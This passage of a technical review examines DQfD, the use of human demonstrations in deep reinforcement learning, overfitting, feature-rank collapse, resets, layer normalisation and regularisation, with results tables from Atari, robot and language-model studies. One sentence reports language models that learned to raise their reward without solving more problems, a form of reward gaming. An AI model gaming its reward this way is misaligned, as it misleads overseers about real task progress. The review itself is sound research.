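*Hybrid RL* (2022) bounds the first bracket by the network's errors in the Bellman equation on the states and actions the expert visits, and the second by its errors on those the agent visits. If both sets of errors are small, the agent must do nearly as well as the expert. The agent's own play provides the data to reduce the second set, but without continued training on the demonstrations, the network could forget them and the first set could grow again. The full guarantee relies on assumptions that real networks may not meet. It also requires roughly equal weight on old and new data, and DQfD gives its demonstrations far less weight than that.

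### Results on 42 games

In 41 of the 42 games, DQfD scored higher over the first million steps than the same kind of agent without demonstrations. The agent without demonstrations needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. If each step is one video frame, a million steps is about four and a half hours of play and 83 million is 16 days. When an agent has to learn while controlling a real robot or data centre, this early advantage could determine whether reinforcement learning is usable.

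The final scores are much less one-sided. Each is the average over the agent's best three million steps, and the agent without demonstrations scored higher in 22 of the 42 games. Several of these differences are tiny, such as 99.3 against 99.1 in Boxing.

Hester and colleagues also report that DQfD beat the human's best episode in 14 games. Their per-game scores show only 13, because DQfD averaged 2,325 in Amidar and the human's best was 2,341. In all of the 13 except Hero and James Bond, the agent without demonstrations also beat the human, so those 11 results are due mostly to reinforcement learning.

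| Game | Demonstrated transitions | Human's best | Imitation only | No demonstrations | DQfD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Road Runner | 5,574 | 20,200 | 8,795 | 51,688 | 50,200 |
| Private Eye | 10,899 | 74,456 | 43,048 | 154 | 42,457 |
| Pong | 17,719 | 0 | −20.4 | 16.7 | 10.7 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 17,949 | 34,900 | 576 | 0.1 | 4,638 |
| Hero | 32,907 | 99,320 | 5,903 | 22,290 | 105,929 |
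| Q-Bert | 75,472 | 99,450 | 5,134 | 20,694 | 21,793 |

The size of the dataset does not predict the gain. Q-Bert has the most demonstrations, but they raised the final score by only 5%. Private Eye has a seventh as many, and they raised the score from 154 to 42,457. Five games have almost the same amount of data, between 17,400 and 18,000 transitions. Among these, demonstrations took the agent from nothing to thousands of points in Montezuma's Revenge, tripled its score in Atlantis and added 10% in Demon Attack. In Pong and Ice Hockey, scores were lower with demonstrations. Across all 42 games, DQfD finished ahead in 11 of the 21 with the smallest datasets and 9 of the 21 with the largest.

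It seems to matter more whether the demonstrations show the agent something it would not have found alone. In Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained without demonstrations almost never reaches a reward. In Road Runner, agents usually find a way of scoring that is very different from how people play, so human demonstrations help little in the long run.

Hero is the best evidence that DQfD does more than copy its demonstrations. Imitation alone scored 5,903 and reinforcement learning alone scored 22,290, but DQfD, which combines the two, scored 105,929, more than the human's best. Whatever the network memorised from the 37 minutes of human play did not prevent this improvement. In Private Eye, however, DQfD did no better than the network that only imitated.

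### Removing losses, and three rival methods

Hester and colleagues removed two of the losses, one at a time, and tested the agent on Montezuma's Revenge and Q-Bert. Without the margin loss, the agent started with much lower scores and improved more slowly, as expected if the network had learned ungrounded values during pre-training. Removing the ten-step loss lowered early scores nearly as much.

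"Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations" also compares DQfD with three earlier ways of using demonstrations, giving each one prioritised replay and ten-step targets to make the comparison fair. Replay Buffer Spiking fills the buffer with demonstrations at the start but doesn't keep them. Human Experience Replay keeps them and mixes them into every batch. Neither has a loss that favours the expert's action, and both did much worse than DQfD and the third method, Accelerated DQN with Expert Trajectories, which do have one. The third method is essentially DQfD with cross-entropy, the usual loss for behaviour cloning, in place of the margin loss. It came closest to DQfD but still did worse in both games.

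Cross-entropy may conflict more with the Bellman equation, because it never stops pushing the values apart. To give the human's action a probability of 99% among 18 actions, the network has to assign it a value 7.4 higher than all the others. In Pong, that difference would be worth more than ten points.

The margin loss may matter less when an agent plays from the beginning. Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (*Observe and Look Further*, 2018) tested a successor to DQfD on the same 42 games, with the same human player's episodes. Their agent has no pre-training. Demonstrations make up a quarter of each batch throughout training, and the margin loss applies only to the human's best episode. With the same type of network as DQfD, the agent beat that episode in 32 games.

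When Pohlen and colleagues removed the margin loss in six games, including Montezuma's Revenge, the scores did not change significantly. They think this is because the loss covered only one episode. Another possible reason is that 128 copies of their agent were playing from the start, so it could test and correct its ungrounded values immediately. In DQfD, those values can spread for 750,000 updates before the agent starts playing.

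Pohlen's agent did much worse without demonstrations in games with rare rewards. In Seaquest, where random exploration works well, demonstrations did not improve its performance. DQfD, by contrast, had scored more than six times as much in that game as its counterpart without demonstrations, so the value of demonstrations also depends on how well the agent explores without them.

### Does DQfD overfit its demonstrations?

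Hester and colleagues argue that pre-training needs all four losses for the agent to learn a representation that remains stable after the switch to reinforcement learning, but they tested only two of them. They never removed the L2 penalty or varied its strength, and they did not measure error on held-out demonstrations. Their comparison with an agent trained without demonstrations does not isolate the penalty's effect, because that agent also lacks the pre-training and the margin loss.

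In 31 games, DQfD began play with higher scores than the network that had only imitated the human, which looks like evidence of better generalisation. Hester and colleagues credit the TD loss. They may be right, since predicting rewards could make the network learn features that predicting actions does not require. But the imitation network also used cross-entropy instead of DQfD's margin loss, so the TD loss was not the only difference.

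In most games, the imitation network made errors on its own training data, which is surprising because it had seen the data so many times. For Pong, 750,000 updates mean about 1,350 passes over the recordings. Missing information could explain some of the errors. The four images cover only about a quarter of a second, roughly a person's reaction time, so the human was often responding to something in the oldest image or even earlier. People also act differently in situations that look the same. The L2 penalty, which the imitation network also used, may have made memorising harder too. The errors don't rule out overfitting, because a network can memorise some screens and still get others wrong.

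The only later test of the L2 penalty involves much smaller problems. Chen, Tangkaratt and colleagues (2018), in *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration*, used DQfD as a baseline on four simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, with 100 to 3,000 demonstrated steps. They left out both the L2 penalty and the multi-step loss because these "brought no benefit to training", but they give no figures for this. Their networks had only two hidden layers of 64 units and no images to process, so they could memorise far less than DQfD's network, which has 3.3 million parameters. The finding is therefore weak evidence about Atari.

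Gao and colleagues report that DQfD overfits on the racing game Torcs. Three non-experts each played for three hours, which gave about 150,000 transitions, seven times DQfD's average for an Atari game. DQfD, with an L2 penalty, did well at first, but Gao's own method, Normalized Actor-Critic, soon overtook it. Gao and colleagues write in a caption that DQfD "overfits in the end", while in the main text they suggest a different explanation, that the margin loss may do harm when the demonstrations are imperfect. They held out 4,500 transitions to monitor the error in the Bellman equation, which could have helped to decide between the two explanations, but they don't report the result.

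Another of their experiments suggests that the margin loss is the cause. In a small grid world with two routes to a goal, they demonstrated only the longer route. Once the agents could play, Normalized Actor-Critic found the shorter route, but DQfD kept to the longer one. Both agents stored their Q-values in a table with an entry for each position and action, so they had no features to overfit. DQfD's failure must therefore have come from its loss.

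Bad demonstrations expose the same weakness. *Hybrid RL* tests DQfD on Montezuma's Revenge with 100,000 transitions from a trained agent, some of them replaced with random play. DQfD did well with purely expert data, worse when 20% was random, and failed when half was. A method that used Q-learning alone, with no loss for copying, still succeeded with the half-random data. In Chen's spacecraft task, where the expert was deliberately imperfect, DQfD took longer to solve it than the agent without demonstrations.

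The clearest hint of overfitting in the ordinary sense comes from Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues' *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (2019). They built eight tasks in a simulated 3D world where the objects, colours and starting positions change in every episode, and recorded 100 demonstrations of each task. Their agent, R2D3, has a memory and learns by Q-learning from a mixture of demonstrations and its own play. It learned six of the tasks. Behaviour cloning and a version of R2D3 without the memory, which they treat as equivalent to DQfD, learned none.

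Gulcehre and colleagues then trained 120 agents with different proportions of demonstrations. Lower proportions consistently did better. In four tasks the best proportion was 1 in 256, or one demonstrated sequence in every eight batches, and in the other two the proportion made little difference. They suggest that higher proportions may risk overfitting to the demonstrations. That would fit the design of the tasks, where copying a recorded series of actions is useless in a new episode. But a higher proportion also means each batch contains less of the agent's own experience, which the agent needs to correct its Q-values, and Gulcehre and colleagues did not measure the two effects separately.

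DQfD's own recordings would allow a more direct test, which none of these later studies ran. Most games have five episodes, so one could pre-train on four, with and without the L2 penalty, compute the margin loss on the fifth, and then let each network play. If the penalty lowered the loss on the fifth episode and raised the game scores, overfitting would be hurting the agent's performance.

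## What happens to the representation when reinforcement learning begins

Once DQfD finishes pre-training and starts to play, the values its network must predict begin to change. Suppose the human in the Pong recordings usually missed balls hit into the top corner, so the network learned a low value for screens showing such a ball. If the agent later learns to return these shots, the correct values rise for those screens and for the screens that lead to them. The agent also reaches paddle positions that the human never reached.

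The last layer can make these corrections by itself only if the features φ(s) differ between screens whose values differ. If pre-training has left those screens with nearly the same features, the earlier layers must change first, and a network can lose the ability to change them. Most of the evidence comes from agents that learned only from their own play, so it applies to demonstrations by analogy.

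### Early overtraining and resets

Nikishin and colleagues damaged an agent beyond recovery by training it with 1,000 updates per data point. DQfD's pre-training makes about 35 updates per transition on an average Atari game and 135 on Road Runner, where DQfD still learned to play well. Batch sizes may differ, so the comparison is rough, but DQfD's pre-training is clearly much milder.

Less extreme training can also do harm. An agent that made only nine updates per step of play failed, although a fresh network learned quickly from the data it had collected. DQN makes one update every four steps, so if DQfD does the same, the risk comes mainly from its pre-training.

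Nikishin and colleagues' remedy is to give the last few layers new random weights at regular intervals and keep the replay buffer. They tested it on three agents: SPR, which learns Atari games from 100,000 steps of play; SAC, which controls simulated robots from joint readings; and DrQ, which controls them from camera images.

| Agent | What they reset | Score without resets | Score with resets |
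| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPR | Last of 5 layers, every 20,000 steps | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC | All layers, every 200,000 steps | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ | Last 3 of 7 layers, every 200,000 steps | 569 | 762 |

The Atari scores are fractions of a human's score, and the others are out of 1,000. Each score is an average over the middle half of the results. The agents usually regained their old level within a few thousand steps, because the buffer still held all their past experience. Emptying the buffer as well hurt performance a lot.

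Resets helped most when the agent reused its data heavily. At 32 updates per step, they more than doubled SAC's score. They raised SPR's score by up to 40% with 20-step targets but not at all with three-step targets. DQfD uses ten-step targets, which fall between the two.

In one task with rare rewards, DrQ reached the goal in about 2% of its episodes but learned nothing from them. With resets, it learned to solve the task, so exploration was not the obstacle.

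A reset would suit DQfD in principle, because its demonstrations stay in the buffer permanently and the new layers could learn from them again. But Nikishin and colleagues did not test agents with demonstrations. A reset also makes the agent perform badly for a while, which may be unacceptable on a real robot.

### Features that lose rank

Counting the independent directions that features use is one way to see whether they can support new values. For example, suppose a network with two features processes two Pong screens, one where the agent is about to win a point and one where it is not. If the features are (1, 0) for the first screen and (0, 1) for the second, the last layer can give the screens the values 1 and 0 with the weights (1, 0).

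Now suppose training has moved the features to (1, 1) and (1, 0.99). The last layer can still produce the values 1 and 0, but only with the weights (−99, 100). Gradient descent takes a very long time to reach such weights, and an error of 0.01 in the second feature would change the value by 1.

To measure this, stack the features of many states as the rows of a matrix Φ and compute its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure how strongly the features vary in each independent direction. The effective rank is the smallest k for which

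(σ₁ + … + σ_k) / (σ₁ + … + σ_d) ≥ 0.99

The first pair of screens has singular values 1 and 1, so its effective rank is 2. The second pair has singular values 1.995 and 0.005. The larger value accounts for 99.7% of their sum, so the effective rank is 1.

In *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues trained DQN on fixed Atari recordings and found that only 20 to 100 of its 512 feature directions remained active. The agent's scores generally fell along with the number of active directions (the rank). The rank still fell with four times as much data, and it fell sooner with more updates per step of play.

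The cause appears to be bootstrapping, training a network on targets built from its own estimates. When Kumar and colleagues replaced those targets with the rewards that actually followed each state, the rank did not collapse. They also prove how the loss of rank builds up in simplified networks. Gradient descent strengthens strong directions faster than weak ones, so some detail disappears. In supervised learning, fixed labels keep correcting the network, but in Q-learning the simplified outputs become part of the next targets, so those targets lack the detail too.

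This mechanism applies to DQfD even before it starts playing, because it refreshes its bootstrapped targets 75 times during pre-training. The margin loss may counteract the mechanism, because it uses the human's recorded actions as fixed labels. Pure cloning doesn't use bootstrapping, but it can collapse features in another way. This happened in the robot model π0, where the features formed a single cluster for each task.

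Kumar and colleagues tried to keep the rank from falling by penalising the difference σ₁² − σ_d² between the largest and smallest squared singular values. On 5% of DQN's recorded data, the penalty improved DQN in all 16 games tested, with a median gain of 74.5%. This 5% sample still contained 2.5 million transitions per game, over 100 times as many as DQfD's average demonstration set. When the agents played the games themselves and updated often, the penalty helped one type of agent but lowered DQN's median score by 11.5%. Low rank may therefore be partly a symptom of another problem.

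Resets improved scores in Nikishin and colleagues' experiments, but they may work by repairing something other than rank. In a small grid world, Kumar and colleagues gave the network new random weights before every round of training, and its rank still collapsed.

### Capacity to fit new targets

Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, measured adaptability more directly. They trained a network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits to match the outputs of another network with random weights. Then they replaced the random network with a new one and continued training, 30 times in all, with the same number of updates each time. Small networks became steadily worse at fitting the new targets, while networks with around a million parameters became better.

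That is about 1,000 parameters per image. DQfD has about 150 per transition on average and 590 on Road Runner, so its network is large relative to its data, but less so than the networks that avoided the problem. The ratio is a crude guide, because fitting Q-values may be harder than matching a random network's outputs.

Lyle and colleagues ran a similar test on saved copies of three Atari agents. They trained each copy for 50,000 steps on random targets and measured the remaining error. In most games, copies saved later in training had modestly higher error.

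Lyle's measure of feature rank counts the singular values of Φ/√n above a fixed threshold, where n is the number of states. It can detect when all the features shrink toward zero, which effective rank misses. If the two Pong screens had the features (0.001, 0) and (0, 0.001), the effective rank would still be 2, but Lyle's rank with a threshold of 0.01 would be 0.

This collapse is most likely in games with rare rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge. Until the agent finds a reward, a network that outputs zero for every screen has no TD error, so nothing in training preserves its features. Demonstrations may help by supplying rewards from the first update.

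Lyle and colleagues' remedy, InFeR, adds ten extra outputs to the network and trains them to keep matching their initial values (scaled up by 100). With InFeR, a double DQN agent that had scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge overtook the more elaborate Rainbow agent late in training. InFeR slowed learning in a few other games, such as Asteroids. Doubling the width of the last hidden layer reduced the slowdown and sometimes removed it, which suggests that the restricted network had lacked room for new features.

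### TD error on held-out transitions

Feature rank indicates whether a network could represent new values, but not whether its current values are right for states outside the training data. In *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting*, Li, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested the current values by computing the TD error on held-out transitions.

SAC gets worse when it makes more updates per step. One possible explanation is that an overtrained agent plays badly and so collects bad data. To rule this out, researchers trained agents on the recorded experience of another, successful agent, released gradually as if the new agent were collecting it. More updates still hurt, even when they shuffled the recordings so that the mix of data no longer changed over time.

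Next, they compared four methods of choosing between agents trained with 1, 3, 9 and 20 updates per step. Each method picks the agent that scores lowest on a particular measure. The table gives the chosen agent's average rank by actual reward, where 1 is the best of the four agents and random choice would average 2.5.

| Measure | Fish-swimming task | Average of seven tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TD error on held-out transitions | 1.36 | 1.61 |
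| TD error on training transitions | 2.44 | 1.70 |
| Difference between estimated and true Q-values | 2.22 | 1.70 |
| Extra Q-value given to the policy's actions over recorded ones | 2.28 | 1.82 |

Held-out TD error was by far the best measure on the fish task. Over all seven tasks, it beat training error by only 0.1, and each of the two figures had a standard error of about 0.05. Li and colleagues caution that the measure indicates failure but does not prove overfitting, because the targets keep changing.

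They also used held-out TD error to choose a form of regularisation during training. Five agents with different forms of regularisation share one replay buffer, and the one with the lowest error usually chooses the next action. Across 13 tasks, this method had an average rank of 3.15 among seven methods, compared with 3.60 for the best fixed choice. It chose poorly on one task, swinging up a two-part pendulum.

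TD error can be compared only between agents that share a buffer, because it depends on the size of the rewards. An agent that has never scored can predict zero everywhere and have almost no error, while a better agent has larger values to predict and therefore more error. Comparing TD error on a held-out DQfD episode is likewise valid only for networks trained on the same data.

### Layer normalisation

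A network that has seen few states and actions can assign absurdly high values to others. Layer normalisation limits this by rescaling the features of each input separately. For a list z of d numbers with mean μ and variance v, it computes

ẑ_i = (z_i − μ) / √(v + c)

where c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For example, (3, 1, −1, −3) becomes about (1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34). If all four numbers were a thousand times larger, the result would be the same.

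A limit on the Q-value follows in three steps. First, the squared differences from the mean add up to d · v, so the squares of the normalised numbers add up to d · v / (v + c), which is at most d. The length of ẑ is therefore at most √d. Second, the network replaces negative numbers with zero, which cannot make the list longer. Third, multiplying by the last layer's weights w gives at most the product of the two lengths. Leaving out constant terms and any learned rescaling,

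|Q(s, a)| ≤ ‖w‖ · √d

With 512 features and a weight vector of length 0.5, no Q-value can exceed 11.3, however unfamiliar the input. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) gives the bound as ‖w‖, which assumes that the normalised feature vector has a length of at most 1. Standard layer normalisation needs an extra factor of √d, where d is the number of features.

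The limit can still rise if training enlarges w. In Ball's agent, the action is an input to the network and all actions share the same w, so larger weights would also change the values of recorded actions, and training on the data would correct those values. DQfD's network has separate output weights for each of the 18 joystick actions. If the human never used an action, the recorded rewards give no direct evidence about its weights. Layer normalisation would therefore protect DQfD better against unfamiliar screens than against untried actions.

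Ball and colleagues tested their agent, RLPD, on three tasks in which a simulated hand spins a pen, opens a door or moves a ball. The usual dataset has 500 recordings, most of them from a cloned policy. When they kept only the 22 human demonstrations, RLPD still did better than earlier methods. Without layer normalisation, it made no progress on any task.

This is the strongest evidence here that constraining a value network matters when demonstrations are few. But RLPD starts from random weights and interacts with the environment from the start of training, so the experiment does not show that layer normalisation would repair a network already damaged by pre-training.

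Layer normalisation has also helped other agents, although its effect can depend on which network it is added to. In *Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), adding it to the value network made training faster and more stable. Adding it only to the policy network gave worse results on one task, which involved a simulated running robot.

### Half old data, half new

RLPD draws half of each training batch from prior recordings and half from its own play. DQfD also keeps its demonstrations, but they probably make up only about 5% of a batch, even with their sampling bonus. If they made up half of every batch, DQfD would train on the average demonstration set about 9,200 times during 50 million transitions of play, so the value network would need good protection against overfitting.

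With the 22 demonstrations, equal shares worked better than simply loading them into the replay buffer at the start. In the pen task, equal shares put more rewards in each batch and improved exploration. In the door task, exploration was equally good either way, but equal shares made the agent's results more consistent.

The exact share of prior data in each batch mattered little in Ball's tests. A 25% share gave a slightly better final result on one walking task but slower and less reliable learning where rewards were rare. Training on prior data alone did badly. In Gulcehre's 3D tasks, however, the best share was often one demonstrated sequence in 256, so 50% is a reasonable starting point but not a general rule. *SERL* (2024) applies Ball's method to real robots, with half-and-half batches and layer normalisation.

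### Cloned policies with too few options

Even with undamaged features, a cloned policy may never try some of the expert's actions. Wagenmaker and colleagues proposed posterior behavioural cloning to address this. They train several networks on random resamplings of the demonstrations and measure how much the networks' predicted actions disagree. They then train the policy on the recorded actions plus random noise, adding more noise where the networks disagree more. The policy therefore tries a wider range of actions in states that the demonstrations cover poorly.

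On a real robot arm with ten demonstrations of putting a toy corn cob in a pot, the ordinary clone improved from 3 successes in 20 trials to 5 after 100 practice attempts. The policy trained with noise improved from 7 to 13. Twenty trials are few, but the results on 16 simulated tasks were similar. Both policies started at 22% to 24% on those tasks, and after 2,000 attempts the ordinary clone reached 36% and the policy trained with noise reached 63%. Adding the same amount of noise everywhere gave 48%.

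In these tests, practice trained only a separate Q-function, which chose the best of several actions that the policy proposed. The policy network stayed fixed, so the ordinary clone's smaller gain can't come from features that failed to adapt. In one simulated lifting task, Wagenmaker and colleagues also swapped the policies between practice and testing. The wider choice of actions helped at test time even when the ordinary clone had collected all the practice data.

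Language models have a similar problem. Developers often fine-tune a model on worked solutions, which is behaviour cloning with words in place of actions, and then use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. Suppose a useful approach has a 1% chance of appearing in each attempt. Sixteen attempts will include it 15% of the time. If more fine-tuning cuts the chance to 0.01%, sixteen attempts will include it only 0.16% of the time, so reinforcement learning can almost never reward it.

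According to the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), many passes over the data help when fine-tuning is the last stage but may be undesirable before reinforcement learning. *SignalReasoner* (2026) reports such a case in a 3-billion-parameter model, where accuracy after reinforcement learning was noticeably lower when training started from the final fine-tuned checkpoint than from an earlier one. The paper's explanation is that the final model's answers had become too uniform, but the lower accuracy alone does not rule out damaged features.

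Stopping fine-tuning too early can also hurt reinforcement learning. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compares checkpoints after 1,000 to 4,000 steps of fine-tuning. Results after reinforcement learning rose sharply at 2,000 steps, and the model remained adaptable when fine-tuned for longer. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025), models that began reinforcement learning from an early checkpoint learned to raise their reward without solving more problems.

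The best cloned model is not always the best starting point for reinforcement learning. In *PriFT* (2026), one fine-tuning method produced a better model than standard fine-tuning did, but that model gained less from reinforcement learning, especially when it had 16 attempts at each problem. By contrast, in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), a method that kept the model's answers more varied improved slowly at first and then overtook the standard one.

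### Robots that practise after cloning

Reinforcement learning has greatly improved several recent robot policies that were first trained on few demonstrations. In *π_RL* (2025), a π0.5 policy cloned from a small set of demonstrations succeeded in 43.9% of the long tasks in LIBERO. Reinforcement learning with a reward only for success raised this to 94.0%. Some cloning was essential because the policy had to succeed occasionally to get any reward to learn from. *EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) reports 30 successes in 30 trials on every real-robot task tested, after an average of 19 minutes of practice.

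Both started from networks with extensive pretraining, so they are weak evidence about a network like DQfD's that begins with random weights. *RL Token* (2026) avoids much of the risk by training only small policy and value networks during practice. These networks take a compact summary of the large model's features as input, and training keeps the policy's actions close to the large model's. This made the hardest part of some real tasks, such as plugging in a charger, up to three times as fast.

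Kripner and Straka did not have this success with their chess robot. They cloned a policy from 1,000 simulated demonstrations, let it make 1,000 attempts, and trained a new policy on both. In some versions, they labelled each moment of an attempt as good or bad, then conditioned the new policy on the "good" label when it chose actions. In others, a scripted expert stepped in whenever the robot was about to fail. All the policies in the table were trained for the same number of updates.

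| Training data | Success in 1,000 trials |
| --- | --- |
| Demonstrations only | 29.9% |
| Plus successful attempts | 32.9% |
| Plus all attempts, labelled by a value function | 30.0% |
| Plus all attempts, labelled by final outcome | 29.8% |
| Plus coached attempts, labelled | 34.7% |

The margin of error is about three points for each policy. The coached policy's lead was statistically significant on these trials, but on an easier set it did worse than cloning alone, at 46% compared with 50%. Ten times as many demonstrations and attempts did not help either, with labelling by outcome at 46% and cloning alone at 48%.

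They also tried actual reinforcement learning, training a small network to adjust each joint by up to 3 degrees while the cloned policy stayed fixed. Success did not measurably change in any of four runs.

These results don't show that cloning had ruined the policy's features, because each new policy in the table started from the original pretrained model and the small correcting network took its input directly from the simulator. The failure probably has more to do with what the policy could learn from the attempts. The successful ones mostly repeated what it could already do, and the value function's labels were only moderately reliable on new attempts. The policy had learned to use the outcome labels, since its success rate fell from 30% to 24% when Kripner and Straka asked it for bad actions, but it only matched cloning when they asked for good ones.

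## Penalties, dropout, bottlenecks and weight averaging

Kripner and Straka improved their chess robot a lot by changing how its training on demonstrations ended, while letting it practise brought almost no improvement. Several changes of this kind need no new demonstrations. Some limit what the network can memorise, and others reduce random noise in its weights.

Researchers have tested dropout, bottlenecks, early stopping, learning-rate cool-downs and weight averaging on agents that act. There is much less evidence on the L2 penalty with few demonstrations, since neither Hester and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues published a comparison with and without it.

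### Penalising large weights

An L2 penalty adds the squares of all the weights θ_i, multiplied by a constant λ, to the ordinary loss L:

J = L + λ · Σ θ_i²

The slope of θ² is 2θ. With a learning rate η, which sets the size of each update, plain gradient descent therefore changes each weight as follows:

θ_i ← (1 − 2ηλ) · θ_i − η · ∂L/∂θ_i

Each update shrinks the weight slightly and then moves it in the direction that improves the fit to the data. A weight stays large only if the data keep moving it away from zero.

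A weight penalty could help DQfD's network handle unfamiliar screens. If a hidden unit responds to none of the recorded screens, the weights leading out of it receive no training signal and, without a penalty, keep their random starting values. If the unit later responds to a new screen, it adds random amounts to the Q-values. The penalty would prevent this by shrinking those weights to zero.

How much DQfD's penalty shrinks idle weights depends on the learning rate and the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into updates). Hester and colleagues' parameter list gives λ as 0.00001 but omits both of these settings. If the learning rate were 0.0001, each update under plain gradient descent would multiply an idle weight by 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹, so the weight would shrink by only 0.15% over the 750,000 updates of pre-training.

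Optimisers such as Adam divide each gradient by its recent typical size plus a small constant c. An idle weight θ = 0.05 has only the penalty's gradient, 2λθ, which is one millionth when λ = 10⁻⁵. If c is much smaller than that, the division scales the gradient up to about 1, and each update moves the weight by roughly the full learning rate η. If c is much larger, each update multiplies the weight by 1 − 2ηλ/c.

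| Optimiser | Idle weight of 0.05 after 750,000 updates |
| --- | --- |
| Plain gradient descent | 0.0499 |
| Rescaling, c = 0.1 | 0.0493 |
| Rescaling, c = 0.00015 | 0.000002 |
| Rescaling, c = 0.00000001 | Near zero within a few thousand updates |

The same λ can therefore leave weights that the data don't affect unchanged or shrink them to zero. Rescaling also makes the penalty uneven across weights that the data do affect. It divides each weight's penalty by the size of that weight's whole gradient, so weights with large gradients shrink least.

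Weight decay avoids this by shrinking every weight separately from the rescaled update. Allshire and colleagues used it with a strength of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.0001 for their two-armed robot. Over 200,000 updates, a weight that receives no gradient shrinks by about 18%, or by 2% in the image encoder, where the learning rate is a tenth as high. They used the same setting throughout their comparison of diffusion policies, so the results don't show how much weight decay contributed.

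Even a strong L2 penalty can favour a misleading cue over the real cause, because it depends only on the size of the weights. Suppose the ball's position and the score both predict the expert's action perfectly in the recordings, but only the ball's position causes it. If the score's input is ten times as large, the network needs a weight of 1 to use the ball and only 0.1 to use the score. The penalty is then a hundred times smaller for the score, so training favours the score.

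### Dropping units, inputs and objects

Dropout sets each feature to zero with probability p during training and divides the remaining ones by 1 − p, which keeps each feature's average value the same. The network has to predict the expert's action from a different random subset each time, so it can't depend on any single feature. When the agent acts, it uses all the features.

Dropout works less well for images because neighbouring features overlap. Suppose the score in Pong affects nine units of the network's feature grid. With p = 0.5, dropout hides all nine at once only one time in 512, so the network can almost always detect the score. Block dropout instead hides square patches of neighbouring units. Object masking goes further and hides every unit that shows the same kind of object.

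*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* describes how to do this without labelling any objects. A separate network first learns to compress each screen into a grid of codes from a set of 512, and to rebuild the screen from them. Similar parts of the screen, such as the two paddles, tend to get the same or similar codes. While the policy trains, the program drops each code with probability 0.5, which hides every grid cell with that code. If the score has a single code, it disappears about half the time.

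Park, Seo and colleagues compared the three kinds of dropout on 27 Atari games, using 20 or 50 episodes per game recorded from a trained DQN agent. The table gives scores as percentages of a human reference, averaged over eight training runs.

| Training | Mean, previous action shown | Median, previous action shown | Mean, ordinary screen | Median, ordinary screen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
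| Plain behaviour cloning | 73.2 | 44.1 | 82.0 | 46.7 |
| Random units | 79.0 | 47.4 | 91.5 | 53.3 |
| Blocks | 91.7 | 49.8 | 99.0 | 47.7 |
| Objects | 105.6 | 51.2 | 114.9 | 53.6 |

Object masking has the highest means, but its median on ordinary screens is almost the same as plain dropout's. Its advantage therefore comes from large gains in some games, such as Crazy Climber and Enduro. In Demon Attack with the ordinary screen, however, it scored 0, compared with 239 for plain cloning. Some of the gains may also come from initializing the policy's image layers with the compression network's weights, rather than from the masks.

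With four images as input, as in DQfD, the ranking was slightly different. On eight games with the previous action shown, the mean was 62% for plain cloning, 71% for random-unit dropout, 69% for block dropout and 87% for object dropout. On four simulated driving tasks with 150 demonstrations, average success was 38% for plain cloning, 49% for random-unit dropout, 42% for block dropout and 56% for object dropout. Random-unit dropout beat block dropout in both tests, although it should be the weaker way to hide an object.

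The size of the dataset matters more for DQfD. When Park, Seo and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations, object masking beat both simpler kinds of dropout except when there were only five, the number DQfD most often had. They think the exception arose because the compression network is unstable with so little data. Simpler dropout is therefore better supported for a dataset of DQfD's size.

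Dropout can also remove a whole input from a robot's policy. Joint positions are a good candidate because they can reveal which moment of a recording the robot is in and how it has just been moving. Allshire and colleagues remove them from a random 10% of training examples, so the policy also has to learn to act from the images, though it can still rely on joint positions in the other 90%. As with weight decay, they used the same setting for all the diffusion policies they compared, so its effect is unknown.

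All of these tests used behaviour cloning, where the labels are fixed. Dropout could make DQfD's bootstrapped targets noisier.

### Limiting what the features record

An information bottleneck limits the total amount of information in the features instead of hiding parts of them at random. Let X be the network's input, Z its features and A the expert's action. The mutual information I(X; Z) measures, in bits, how much the features reveal about the input. Training minimises

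β · I(X; Z) − I(Z; A)

The first term penalises detail, the second rewards information about the action, and β sets the balance between them.

In DQfD's Pong recordings, features that identify each of the 17,719 recorded states hold about 14 bits. Features that only distinguish three equally common paddle movements hold 1.6 bits, which would be enough to predict the action. A bottleneck discourages the network from memorising individual frames by limiting this extra information.

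In *Rethinking Latent Redundancy in Behavior Cloning*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied this to robots. They replaced the second term with the usual squared error in the predicted actions. To estimate the first, they trained a small extra network to tell real pairs of inputs and features from shuffled ones. The easier the real pairs are to recognise, the more information the features must contain about the inputs. This gives a lower bound on I(X; Z), so a low estimate doesn't guarantee that the features contain little information.

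They tested it on four groups of ten tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, with 45 demonstrations per task. The table gives average success rates over three training runs.

| Policy network | Without bottleneck | With bottleneck |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional, simple layers | 16.8% | 25.7% |
| Convolutional, recurrent | 15.4% | 20.5% |
| Convolutional, transformer | 48.4% | 52.6% |
| Transformers throughout | 48.2% | 53.8% |

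Adding the bottleneck raised success in all 16 combinations of network and task group. In one group, the estimated information in the features fell to a quarter, while success rose by 7.7 points. The bottleneck also helped in several groups with only 10 demonstrations per task.

The true effect may be smaller than the table suggests. Bai and colleagues tried four values of β on LIBERO, and the value they report varies between experiments. If they chose it by success in the same trials, the choice would inflate the bottleneck's measured benefit. With 600 trials per group and success near 50%, the best of four equally good settings would score about 2 percentage points above their average by chance. Differences between training runs would widen this gap. However, they report that a β of around 0.0001 helped consistently in all their experiments.

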